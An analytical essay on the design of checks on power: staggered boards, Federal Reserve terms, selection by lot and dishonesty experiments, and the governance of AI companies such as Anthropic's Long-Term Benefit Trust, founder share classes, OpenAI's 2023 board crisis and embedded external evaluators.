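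A lower Q may be the reason a company adopts a staggered board rather than the result of having one. A struggling company with a Q of 0.80 might adopt a staggered board and recover to 0.85, while a healthier company without one stays at 1.10. Comparing the two would make the staggered board look harmful, even though the first company's Q rose after it adopted one.

Cremers, Litov and Sepe followed the same companies over time, from 1978 to 2011 in an early version of their paper. Companies' value tended to rise after they adopted a staggered board and fall after they dropped one. In the more cautious version published in 2017, they found no evidence that staggered boards lowered value in general, and they found a positive relationship between staggered boards and value among companies that did a lot of research or depended heavily on customers, suppliers and employees. A drug that takes ten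 years to develop reduces reported profits for most of that time, so directors who might lose their seats next spring have a reason to cancel it. A supplier may also hesitate to build a factory for one customer if a new owner could break the arrangement within months.

Following companies over time does not establish cause and effect, because directors may adopt a staggered board when they already have promising plans and may give one up when poor results have left them too weak to resist shareholders.

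Both sets of findings may be right, because they concern different situations. Bebchuk and colleagues measured the loss when a good offer arrives and the board can refuse it. Most companies receive no hostile bid in a given year, and some may gain every year from being able to plan further ahead. The evidence of harm to targets is stronger, because the researchers could observe the offers that shareholders lost. The long-term gains are better supported for research-heavy companies than for companies in general.

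### Whom the delay protects

The same delay can make one body independent and entrench incumbents in another. Asking whom the delay protects and who can still act while it lasts helps to tell the two apart.

At the Federal Reserve, the delay created by staggered terms is meant to protect people who use the currency. A president facing an election may want low interest rates now, while the public bears the resulting inflation later. In a company takeover, the directors may lose their jobs, while the shareholders bear most of the cost if the board turns down a good offer. A delay that protects the directors' jobs at the shareholders' expense is entrenchment. The delay is easier to defend when it also protects research, or employees and suppliers who have relied on the company's promises. The question of whom the delay protects also applies to the boards that control AI companies.

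Defenders of the *Slaughter* ruling could dispute this part of the test by arguing that voters elect the president, so officials the president cannot dismiss are also protected from the voters. The best reply is that Congress, which voters also elect, chose the delay and can repeal it. That reply is weaker for a company whose shareholders cannot end staggered board terms without the directors' agreement.

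The second part of the test concerns emergencies. A president can remove a governor for serious misconduct after giving notice and a hearing, and courts can review the decision. Congress can impeach a governor or change the law. Shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but selling does not remove a bad director, and courts usually defer to directors' business decisions. A staggered body is safer when outsiders can act quickly against proven misconduct but cannot use the same power against members whose votes they dislike. Cook's case shows that this safeguard depends on who judges the evidence of misconduct.

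### A captured board is slow to repair

Suppose a faction controls four of the seven seats on the Federal Reserve Board. To break its majority, a new president has to replace only one of the four members. This takes one year if a faction member's term is the next to expire, but seven years if the terms of the three members outside the faction expire first.

Early resignations could let a faction take control of a board within three years, and the board could then take seven to recover. Members who trust a president may feel free to leave early. Irwin suggests some governors may now do so if they expect the Senate to insist on independent successors. Members of a faction have the opposite incentive when an opponent is in power, and they can stay.

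Removal for cause works only against members who have broken a rule, so it cannot stop a group that votes together for bad reasons but stays within the rules. The Genoese had a similar problem, since their staggered terms could not stop one group of nobles from choosing nearly every governor.

The quickest remedy is to abolish the body or take away its powers, but someone who merely wants control of the body can do the same. President Andrew Jackson believed that the Second Bank of the United States was corrupt. He could appoint and remove only five of its 25 directors, so in 1832 he vetoed the renewal of its charter instead. The country then went without a central bank for almost eighty years. In *Trump v. Cook*, Roberts put much of the blame for the financial panics of that period on Jackson's campaign against the bank.

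## People who seek power, and selection by lot as a way around them

Staggered terms slow a faction that wants to take over a board, but they do not change who wants to sit on it. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says the best-governed city is the one whose rulers are least eager to rule. A powerful post may attract people who want it for bad reasons, such as money, status or the chance to dominate others. If so, vetting starts with applicants who are worse on average than everyone else.

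Suppose one adult in ten is unfit for a post, but three in ten of those who apply for it are. An investigator rejects two thirds of the unfit applicants and, by mistake, a fifth of the fit ones. Out of 100 applicants, 10 unfit and 56 fit people remain, so about 15% of those who pass are unfit. If the post were filled by lot from all adults, without vetting, only 10% of those chosen would be unfit on average. These numbers are invented, and it is far from clear that real applicants are unfit more often than other adults, let alone three times as often.

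### Dice in Bangalore and Copenhagen

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private, wrote down the results and earned half a rupee per point. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied. If all the students had reported honestly, they would have averaged 147 points, and about 1% would have reached 173. Instead, 34% reported 173 or more.

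Students who reported more than the median score were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. That estimate is only weakly significant, but the evidence for the link is stronger across the whole range of scores, where an increase of one standard deviation went with a rise of 4.2 percentage points. Students who kept more for themselves when dividing 50 rupees with a charity were also more likely to prefer government work.

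To test whether cheating at dice predicts corruption in a real job, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, who played for sweets. Researchers had already made surprise visits to the nurses' clinics over two years to see who was at work. Nurses with above-median dice scores were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent while drawing their pay. The nurses' scores did not predict whether the doctor at the same clinic turned up, so badly run clinics are a less likely explanation for the result.

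The usual ways of vetting applicants did less well. Ability tests, which carry most of the weight in Indian civil service exams, neither screened out dishonest applicants nor favoured them. Nurses' answers to questions about bribery and success at work did not predict which of them would be absent. The dice task probably worked better because few people realised what it measured. That advantage would disappear once candidates for an important post had heard of the task.

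In Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries in the world, the pattern was the opposite. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. The students thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on the screen and then reported which number they had thought of. A correct guess earned 2 kroner. An honest student guesses correctly one time in six, so if a student reports *Y* correct guesses in 40 rounds, the estimated share of rounds in which he or she cheated is

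cheat rate = 6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6).

For example, a student who reports 20 correct guesses has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two choices out of eight kinds of job cheated 36% of the time on average, while the others cheated 46% of the time.

### Why the two countries differ

Hanna and Wang use a simple model of who applies. Leaving aside the cost of preparing for the exam, a person prefers a government job if

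k + g(P, C) > f(A).

Here *k* is the government wage, and f(A) is what someone of ability *A* could earn in the private sector. The term g(P, C) is everything else the person gets from the government job. It rises with public spirit, *P*, and also with willingness to cheat, *C*, because a dishonest official can take bribes on top of the salary.

Suppose a government job pays 30 and a job at a private firm pays 40. If bribes are worth 20, a dishonest graduate gets 50 from the government job and takes it, while an honest one who values public service at 5 gets only 35 and joins the firm. If bribes are worth only 2 and the honest graduate values public service at 15, the government job is worth 32 to the dishonest graduate and 45 to the honest one, so only the honest one takes it.

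The Danish results support the pay part of this explanation. New graduates in these fields typically earn about 5,000 kroner a month less in the public sector than in the private. Students who ranked pay among the two most important features of a job cheated more and were 20 percentage points less likely to prefer public service. Those who gave more to charity cheated less and were more likely to prefer public service. These two measures of motivation account for about 30% of the gap in cheating.

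Barfort and colleagues also asked students which sector they would choose at different levels of pay. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, those who still chose the public sector cheated 12 points less than the others. The gap shrank as public pay rose, and once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more than the private one, those who chose it cheated more than the others. Many poorer countries with serious corruption pay their officials more than private employers would.

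Opportunities for bribery may explain the rest of the difference, but this is less certain because neither study varied them. Both studies also relied mainly on the jobs students said they wanted. By the end of 2017, 155 of the Danish students had started work. When Barfort and colleagues used these students' actual jobs, the gap in cheating was about the same, but the group was too small for a reliable result.

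Together, the studies suggest that the people drawn to a post tend to be less honest when it offers dishonest people more than they could get elsewhere. Modest pay and few chances to profit, as in Denmark, can have the opposite effect. But neither study measured the desire for power. Control of a powerful AI system might attract people who want power even if the job paid badly, so those conditions may not be enough.

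### Groups with a leader chosen at random

If eager candidates are the problem, an organisation could choose a leader without regard to who wants the job. Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998), in *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, tried this with groups of students who ranked items by their usefulness for survival in the wild. In both experiments (188 and 167 participants), groups with a randomly chosen leader did better than groups with a systematically chosen one. In the second, they also did better than groups with no leader, and members stuck more closely to their group's decisions.

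The random leaders were in fact chosen by alphabetical order of surname, according to a blog post about the study, *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*. Their groups made better decisions, but saw the leaders as less legitimate and were less satisfied with how the group had reached its decisions. Haslam and colleagues suggest that leaders chosen for their leadership qualities may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of shared identity.

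Ahuja, Srivastava and colleagues, in *(Un)easy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown*, repeated the test in 2019 with 119 women in 21 groups at a college in Delhi. They measured how far each group's ranking was from that of experts, from 0 for a perfect match to 112. Groups with a leader drawn by lot averaged 82.3, those with no leader 86.2, and those led by the woman with the highest score on a leadership questionnaire 87.0. The differences are small, and they are less certain than they look because the analysis counted each group's score once for every member, treating 21 results as 119 independent ones.

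The questionnaire also asked the women to rate their own leadership skills, which is a poor guide to their knowledge of desert survival. When Goldman and Fraas compared ways of choosing leaders in 1965, leaders chosen for their ability at the task got the best results. Selection by lot may therefore work better than a poor test, but no better than a good one.

Elected leaders also did better than leaders chosen by lot in several experiments. Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2015), in *Legitimacy, Communication, and Leadership in the Turnaround Game*, found that elected leaders improved results more than randomly chosen ones in groups stuck in a pattern of poor cooperation. *The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation* compares policies that a group's leader chose with identical policies imposed from outside. People cooperated more under the leader's policy, but only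 if they had elected the leader. A leader chosen by lot may therefore have more trouble getting people to follow an unwelcome decision.

### Does a lot make leaders less selfish?

How leaders treat other people matters more for corruption than how well they rank survival gear. In *How to prevent leadership hubris*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested leaders' treatment of others in a 2020 experiment with 864 students in Zurich, divided into 144 groups of six. Everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups the person with the best score became leader, in a third the leader was drawn by lot from all six members, and in a third the leader was drawn by lot from the top three scorers. The last method copied a rule that the University of Basel adopted in 1718, after powerful families had corrupted the appointment of professors.

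The leader then chose one of four ways to pay the group:

| Option | Leader receives | Each of the other five receives | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| Standard | 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 920 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 420 |

Berger and colleagues expected competition to make overconfident people (those who overestimated their own score) more selfish, because winning would confirm their high opinion of themselves. The table shows how many leaders took one of the two selfish options. The last two columns follow from the paper's regression results.

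| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

Overconfident leaders behaved much better when they were chosen by the mixed method than when they had won outright. When the researchers asked 168 other students what a fair split would be, only 7% chose a selfish option for a leader with the best score. This makes it less likely that the winners behaved worse because they and their groups thought they deserved more.

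The other leaders showed the opposite pattern, which Berger and colleagues did not predict and left to future research. Across all leaders, the three methods produced almost the same number of selfish decisions. An organisation that switched to the mixed method would therefore benefit only if most of its likely leaders were overconfident. That may be true of people who compete for top jobs, and they cite evidence that chief executives are more narcissistic than students. But each of the two main groups had about 25 overconfident leaders, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

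The mixed method also selected somewhat less competent leaders. Leaders with the best score had answered almost seven more questions correctly than the rest of their group, while those drawn from the top three had answered about three and a half more. In *Wie wichtig sind Manager für den Firmenerfolg* (2022), Osterloh, one of the experimenters, and the economist Bruno Frey nevertheless recommend the method for choosing company executives and regret that Swiss voters rejected it for judges.

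### Keeping out bad reasons along with good ones

The philosophical case for lots does not depend on whether they make anyone behave better. Oliver Dowlen, in *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008), calls a draw a "blind break" because judgment has no influence on the choice itself. People use their judgment before the draw, when they decide who goes into the pool, and after it, when they decide what the winner may do. Candidates therefore cannot get the post through bribery, threats or family connections, but they cannot get it through merit either.

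Peter Stone makes a similar argument in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). He calls the effect of a lottery "sanitizing" because it keeps all reasons, good and bad, out of a decision. This is useful when bad reasons would probably decide the matter otherwise, but wasteful when the selectors have good reasons and would act on them. Defenders of the Swiss plan to draw judges by lot from an approved list reasoned similarly.

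Alexander Guerrero goes further and proposes replacing elected legislatures. In *Against Elections* (2014), and later in his book *Lottocracy*, he argues that elections make politicians accountable only if voters know what their representatives are doing. On most subjects voters do not know, while the affected industries follow every detail and help pay for campaigns. Guerrero would divide lawmaking among many assemblies, each responsible for one subject, such as farming or health. Each would have 300 members drawn by lot from all adult citizens for three-year terms, with a hundred replaced every year. Members would hear from experts before deciding. An industry could not help put its allies in office, and each year it would have to start again with a hundred new members.

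### Whom do people chosen by lot answer to?

Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that such assemblies would require everyone else to defer to them blindly. Their members may resemble the public when they arrive, but after weeks of hearings they may hold views that most people do not share. Citizens who disagreed would have no way to influence or replace them. In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Lafont and Nadia Urbinati defend elections against proposals like Guerrero's. People chosen by lot have made no promises to the public. In an election, voters authorise people to act for them and can later withdraw that permission, and the losing side can organise to win next time.

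Laboratory evidence gives this objection some support. In Hamman, Weber and Woon, *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups elected a member to decide how much everyone contributed to a shared fund. They tended to elect generous people and to replace leaders who did not make everyone contribute in full. Selection by lot gives up both advantages. However, in some groups a bare majority used its elected leader to exploit everyone else.

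Someone chosen by lot for a single term also cannot seek re-election and so lacks one incentive to behave well. Brazilian mayors stole more when they could not be re-elected. Audits and criminal penalties can replace part of that incentive, as they did in Athens. They work against theft but not against laziness or poor judgment, which voters can punish without proof.

Guerrero's best reply is that real elections hold politicians to account much less well than the theory suggests. He and his critics therefore disagree partly about how often voters notice bad conduct and remove the person responsible, which is a factual question. In Brazil, the gap between first-term and second-term mayors almost disappeared in towns with local media, which suggests the answer varies from place to place.

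The objection is strongest against replacing a parliament with people chosen by lot. It is weaker against filling a seat on an AI company's ethics board by lot, since the public does not elect those members now. The realistic alternative is appointment by the company's managers, who have an obvious reason to choose people who will not cause trouble.

### People who decline and people who change

Self-selection can return after a draw, because most invited people say no. When the British parliament set up a citizens' assembly on climate change in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households. About 6%, or 1,748 people, offered to take part, and a computer chose 110 of them to match the population by age, sex, education and several other characteristics, including how worried they were about the climate. Organisers can correct for what they measure, but they have no measure of how much someone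 wants influence.

This may not matter much for a weekend assembly, but it would matter more for a body with real power over AI, because people who hoped to use or sell that power would be especially likely to accept a place. Good pay, childcare and a right to return to one's job would bring in more of the people who now refuse. Compulsory service, as for juries, would bring in even more of them, but it is hard to justify for a post that lasts years.

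Selection by lot also does nothing about what happens to people after they take office. Among the nurses in Hanna and Wang's study, those who had worked longer for the government reported higher dice scores. Either service had made them less honest or the dishonest ones had stayed longer, and a fair draw at the start would not have prevented either. Selection by lot therefore needs to be combined with short terms and a group large enough that no member can do serious harm alone.

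### Drawing lots for the oversight of AI

Aviv Ovadya argued in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023) that assemblies chosen by lot should help to make difficult decisions about AI, such as what AI systems may do and who should control them. Several companies and governments have tried smaller versions:

- Meta, with researchers at Stanford University, brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023 to discuss how chatbots should behave. Meta did not bind itself to follow their views.
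- In Britain, 11 people chosen by lot attended events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and published recommendations.
- Belgium invited 60 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends in early 2024 discussing AI, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Their conclusions were advisory.
- Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants came from a survey sample and not from a true lottery. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disabled people, to those it used for its Claude 3 models.

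The Anthropic project came closest to changing an AI system, but the company still decided which principles to adopt. None of the four groups could stop a release, see confidential safety tests or dismiss anyone.

Critics of public consultation have long complained that officials can hear people's views and then do as they like. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) classed consultation without power as tokenism for this reason. The organiser of a panel usually sets the question, invites the experts and decides what to do with the answers. A company can even gain from a panel it ignores, by telling regulators that it consulted the public.

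Governments have responded to advice from such assemblies in very different ways. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. It had no more legal power than the French convention, but the government put the question to a binding referendum in 2018, and 66% voted for the change.

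An ethics board chosen by lot would need similar protection. In 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to an advisory council on AI. Employees objected to one of them, and Google dissolved the council within about a week of announcing it. Drawing the members by lot from a pool of qualified people would have made it harder to accuse Google of choosing its own critics, but Google could still have closed the council.

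To check a controller, a board of this kind would need powers that the controller cannot take back, such as a legal right to delay the release of a system until the board's questions are answered. An outside body would have to decide who is in the pool and run the draw. The members would also need their own technical staff. Otherwise they would depend on the company's engineers to explain the systems, much as new legislators under term limits depend on the agencies they are supposed to oversee.

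## Terms and turnover in the bodies that govern AI companies

Google could dissolve its ethics council within days because nothing obliged it to keep one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has set up an outside body that is harder to remove, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has up to five trustees, who own no shares in the company but choose most of its directors. The trustees serve for one year at a time. Anthropic's seven founders also control a bloc of votes that has no set end date.

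Anthropic had to disclose much of this when it sold shares to the public. Before such a sale, an American company files an S-1, a document that describes the business and who controls it. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and announced on 20 November that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). Investors paid about $93.5 billion for ordinary shares. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for shares without votes.

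### What the Trust can do

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust owns a Class T share, which earns no money but lets the trustees elect and remove directors. The seven-member board supervises the executives and can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, as Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

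Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the Trust now elects three of the seven directors alone and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the committee. The Trust had more power before the share sale, when it could elect four directors, and many accounts still credit it with that power.

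Suppose the trustees want to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the founders do not. The trustees need four votes on the board. They can get three by replacing any of their own directors who disagree, while the three directors elected with the founders' votes will probably back him. The seventh director decides the matter, and the trustees cannot replace that director without the committee. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president and also a founder, sits on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

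### Nine trustees in three years

When a trustee's year ends, the trustees themselves vote on who fills the seat. Nine people have served since Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023:

| Trustee | Post when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | – |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
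| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | August 2026 |
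| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | – |
| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | October 2026 | – |

Vacancies have been common. Only three of the five seats were occupied between April 2024 and June 2025, and one was still empty when Anthropic filed its S-1.

Shah is the only original trustee still serving, so turnover has been fairly quick. But at least three of the five trustees who left did so for other work. Matheny wanted to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano took a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

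Cuéllar's move raises the same problem as a bank examiner's hope of getting a job at the bank. Trustees who know the company may hire them have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions. Requiring former trustees to wait two years before taking a job at the company would largely remove the temptation, but it would also deter some good candidates.

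### The founders' share

Just before the sale, Anthropic created another special share, called Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust has no part in choosing. The share belongs to a company owned by the seven founders, who are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

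*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the special share keeps its 50.1% regardless of what the founders own or how many new shares the company issues. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but this would not reduce their control.

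A majority of the remaining founders decides how to cast these votes. If they cannot agree, the votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Until then, control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. Four must agree while all seven remain, but if only three are left, two could decide most shareholder votes.

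Under Anthropic's plan, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms after the founders' share lapses. The Reuters report on the plan, carried by KSL, notes that large American companies have mostly moved towards electing every director each year instead. As long as the Trust can elect and remove most of the directors, a hostile bidder could not win the board through shareholder votes, even without staggered terms. Staggering would therefore protect the company mainly if the Trust's share had also lapsed.

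Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements among the documents filed with the S-1 that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities. Those votes hardly matter while the founders have a majority, but could help them keep some influence once they lose that majority.

### The employees' vote

Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote on only a few matters, including disputed choices of directors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to run it afterwards.

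One argument for giving employees a formal vote is that they could still refuse if AI had made their work unnecessary, a danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. But employees may not be neutral in a dispute between the Trust and the executives, who set their pay and can dismiss them. According to Rijo, employees who join a competitor lose their voting shares, so they could not leave for a rival in protest and keep their vote.

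### The case for the Trust

A company's directors may feel obliged to accept whatever pays shareholders most. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Ortutay, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even directors who thought Musk unsuitable would have found it hard to refuse his offer, because it was far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh the public good against profit, so its board could turn down such an offer.

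The legal form permits directors to put safety before profit but gives them little reason to. Directors chosen by shareholders have an incentive to please them. The Trust is supposed to give the directors it chooses a motive to put safety first, because they depend for their seats on trustees who gain nothing when the share price rises. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

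One-year terms also make it easier to remove a trustee who becomes lazy, compromised or too friendly with the executives, because the other trustees can decline to renew the appointment without having to prove misconduct. Venetian nobles used short terms this way in 1582, when they let the extra members of the Council of Ten lose their seats.

### Secrecy and slowness

For three years, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the Trust. On 7 October 2026, the LessWrong writer loops complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the public had a right to know who controlled increasingly capable AI. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, made a similar complaint two weeks later. Anthropic then included the trust agreement and the founders' agreement in its October filing, so this criticism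 no longer holds. Anthropic also plans to report every year on its progress towards its mission. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with a commentary from the Trust, which gives the trustees a regular chance to criticise the company in public.

The Trust has been slow to use its powers. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust reached that majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It lost the majority about a month later, when another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. According to loops, the chief executive could break ties. By 7 October the Trust had not replaced Kreps.

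People with the right experience and no financial conflict may be hard to find, particularly when the industry employs or invests in so many of the experts. Still, the trustees could have restored their majority during those five months by filling a seat. Since the share sale, appointing the seventh director has required the committee's consent. By delaying, the Trust may have lost its best chance to fill that seat by itself.

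Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the Trust looks suited to good governance but not to AI safety. The four trustees in office at the time of the S-1 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano, who left in 2024, was the only one of the nine known mainly for technical research on AI safety. The present trustees can judge whether an executive is honest or a process is sound, but they have to rely on someone else's analysis, often the company's own, to judge whether a model is dangerous.

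### Who can overrule the trustees

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a failsafe, because the arrangement was untried and might need correcting. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. Critics replied that shareholders are most likely to use an override when the Trust is doing its job, because that is when the Trust costs them money.

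A Trust that nobody could change would be dangerous if bad trustees took it over, but the people best placed to use the override are also the people the Trust is meant to restrain. A court, or a public official with no shares in the company, could correct a corrupt Trust with less conflict of interest. Anthropic currently argues that its founders are especially well suited to look after its mission and that it needs flexibility in case circumstances change. It declined to comment when Reuters asked about the plan.

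The law professor Kevin Frazier, quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier notes that the founders helped select the first trustees, which may have protected the mission or made the Trust less independent.

The trustees' power to choose their successors increases the risk. Under simple majority voting, three allied trustees could refuse to renew the other two and control all five seats within a year. One-year terms make it easier to remove a bad trustee, but a bad majority could also use them to remove good ones. Empty seats reduce the number of allies needed, so two would have been enough during the fourteen months when only three trustees were serving.

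The founders can currently resist a captured Trust. Once their share lapses, the trustees will have much more power and fewer people able to oppose them. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting an outside body choose one or two trustees, or by filling seats by lot from a list of qualified people. It could also cap total service, since one-year terms do not by themselves force anyone out, and Shah has already served for about three years.

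### OpenAI's board and the events of November 2023

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had a public test of whether a board can remove its chief executive. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and most of its members had no financial stake in it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many investors wanted Altman back, and Microsoft offered jobs to everyone who resigned. Altman returned four days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

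An independent review later found that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety. People still dispute the details, but the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and could not make the dismissal last. It needed the employees, and they sided with him. Presidents in Malawi and Colombia similarly left office because people they needed refused to help them stay.

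If the directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust dismissed Dario Amodei, they would still need engineers to run the models and investors or customers to pay for them. Employees whose wealth depends on the share price have a reason to support a successful chief executive. Automation could make the company less dependent on its staff, which could strengthen either the board or a chief executive who refused to leave.

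In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. The foundation can appoint and remove every director, as it confirmed in an agreement with California's attorney general. On paper, this is more power than Anthropic's Trust has, since the foundation doesn't need the consent of a committee of founders.

The foundation's weakness is that many of its directors also sit on the company's board. To remove a failing board, they would have to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but doubts that directors who sit on both boards can ignore the potential profits. None of the changes appears to have limited how long directors may serve.

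Two people at the foundation are less exposed to this conflict. Zico Kolter sits only on the foundation's board and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can order changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own standards. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, became a foundation director in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

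But this power matters only if the committee steps in. Under OpenAI's ordinary procedure, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe to release. Frazier found no explicit rule in Anthropic's S-1 that leaves such decisions to the board.

### Founders' votes at Meta, Google and SpaceX

At three other leading AI developers, the founders' votes have no end date, and no outside trust chooses directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Outside investors have voted by large majorities for proposals to equalize voting rights, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated them. Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026.

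Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in December 2019, and the company got a new chief executive. They kept their shares with extra voting power and together still held a little over half of the votes in 2025, enough to replace the board. A term limit on chief executives alone would likewise leave control of the board with the same shareholders.

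Investors do not seem to suffer much from arrangements that give founders extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed them by about 2 points. Founders with promising companies may be better able to insist on extra votes, so the votes need not have caused the gains. Share prices also do not measure the harm a founder could do to people who own no shares.

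The table shows who can replace the people in charge:

| Position | Who can replace the holder | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | The trustees | At the end of each one-year term |
| Three Anthropic directors | The Trust | When the Trust decides |
| Three other Anthropic directors | Shareholders, with the founders in control | At shareholder votes |
| Anthropic's seventh director | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent | When both agree |
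| Holders of Anthropic's founder share | Nobody | It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders |
| OpenAI's company directors | The OpenAI Foundation | When the foundation decides |
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | The foundation's own board | When the board decides |
| Directors of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX | Shareholders, with founders in control | At shareholder votes |
| Chief executives | The company's directors | Whenever a majority agrees |

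Only Anthropic's trustees must, at set intervals, either leave or be reappointed by people other than the founders. The trustees also have the least direct control over AI systems, while the chief executives, who have the most, have no fixed term.

### Assessors who work inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside safety researchers work inside the companies. Mowshowitz counts this among the few safety measures Anthropic is willing to take without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

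OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work full time inside a bank. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced anything like the five-year limit for lead examiners at large American banks. The temptation to please a possible future employer may be greater than in banking, because AI companies pay very well and recruit from the same small group of researchers.

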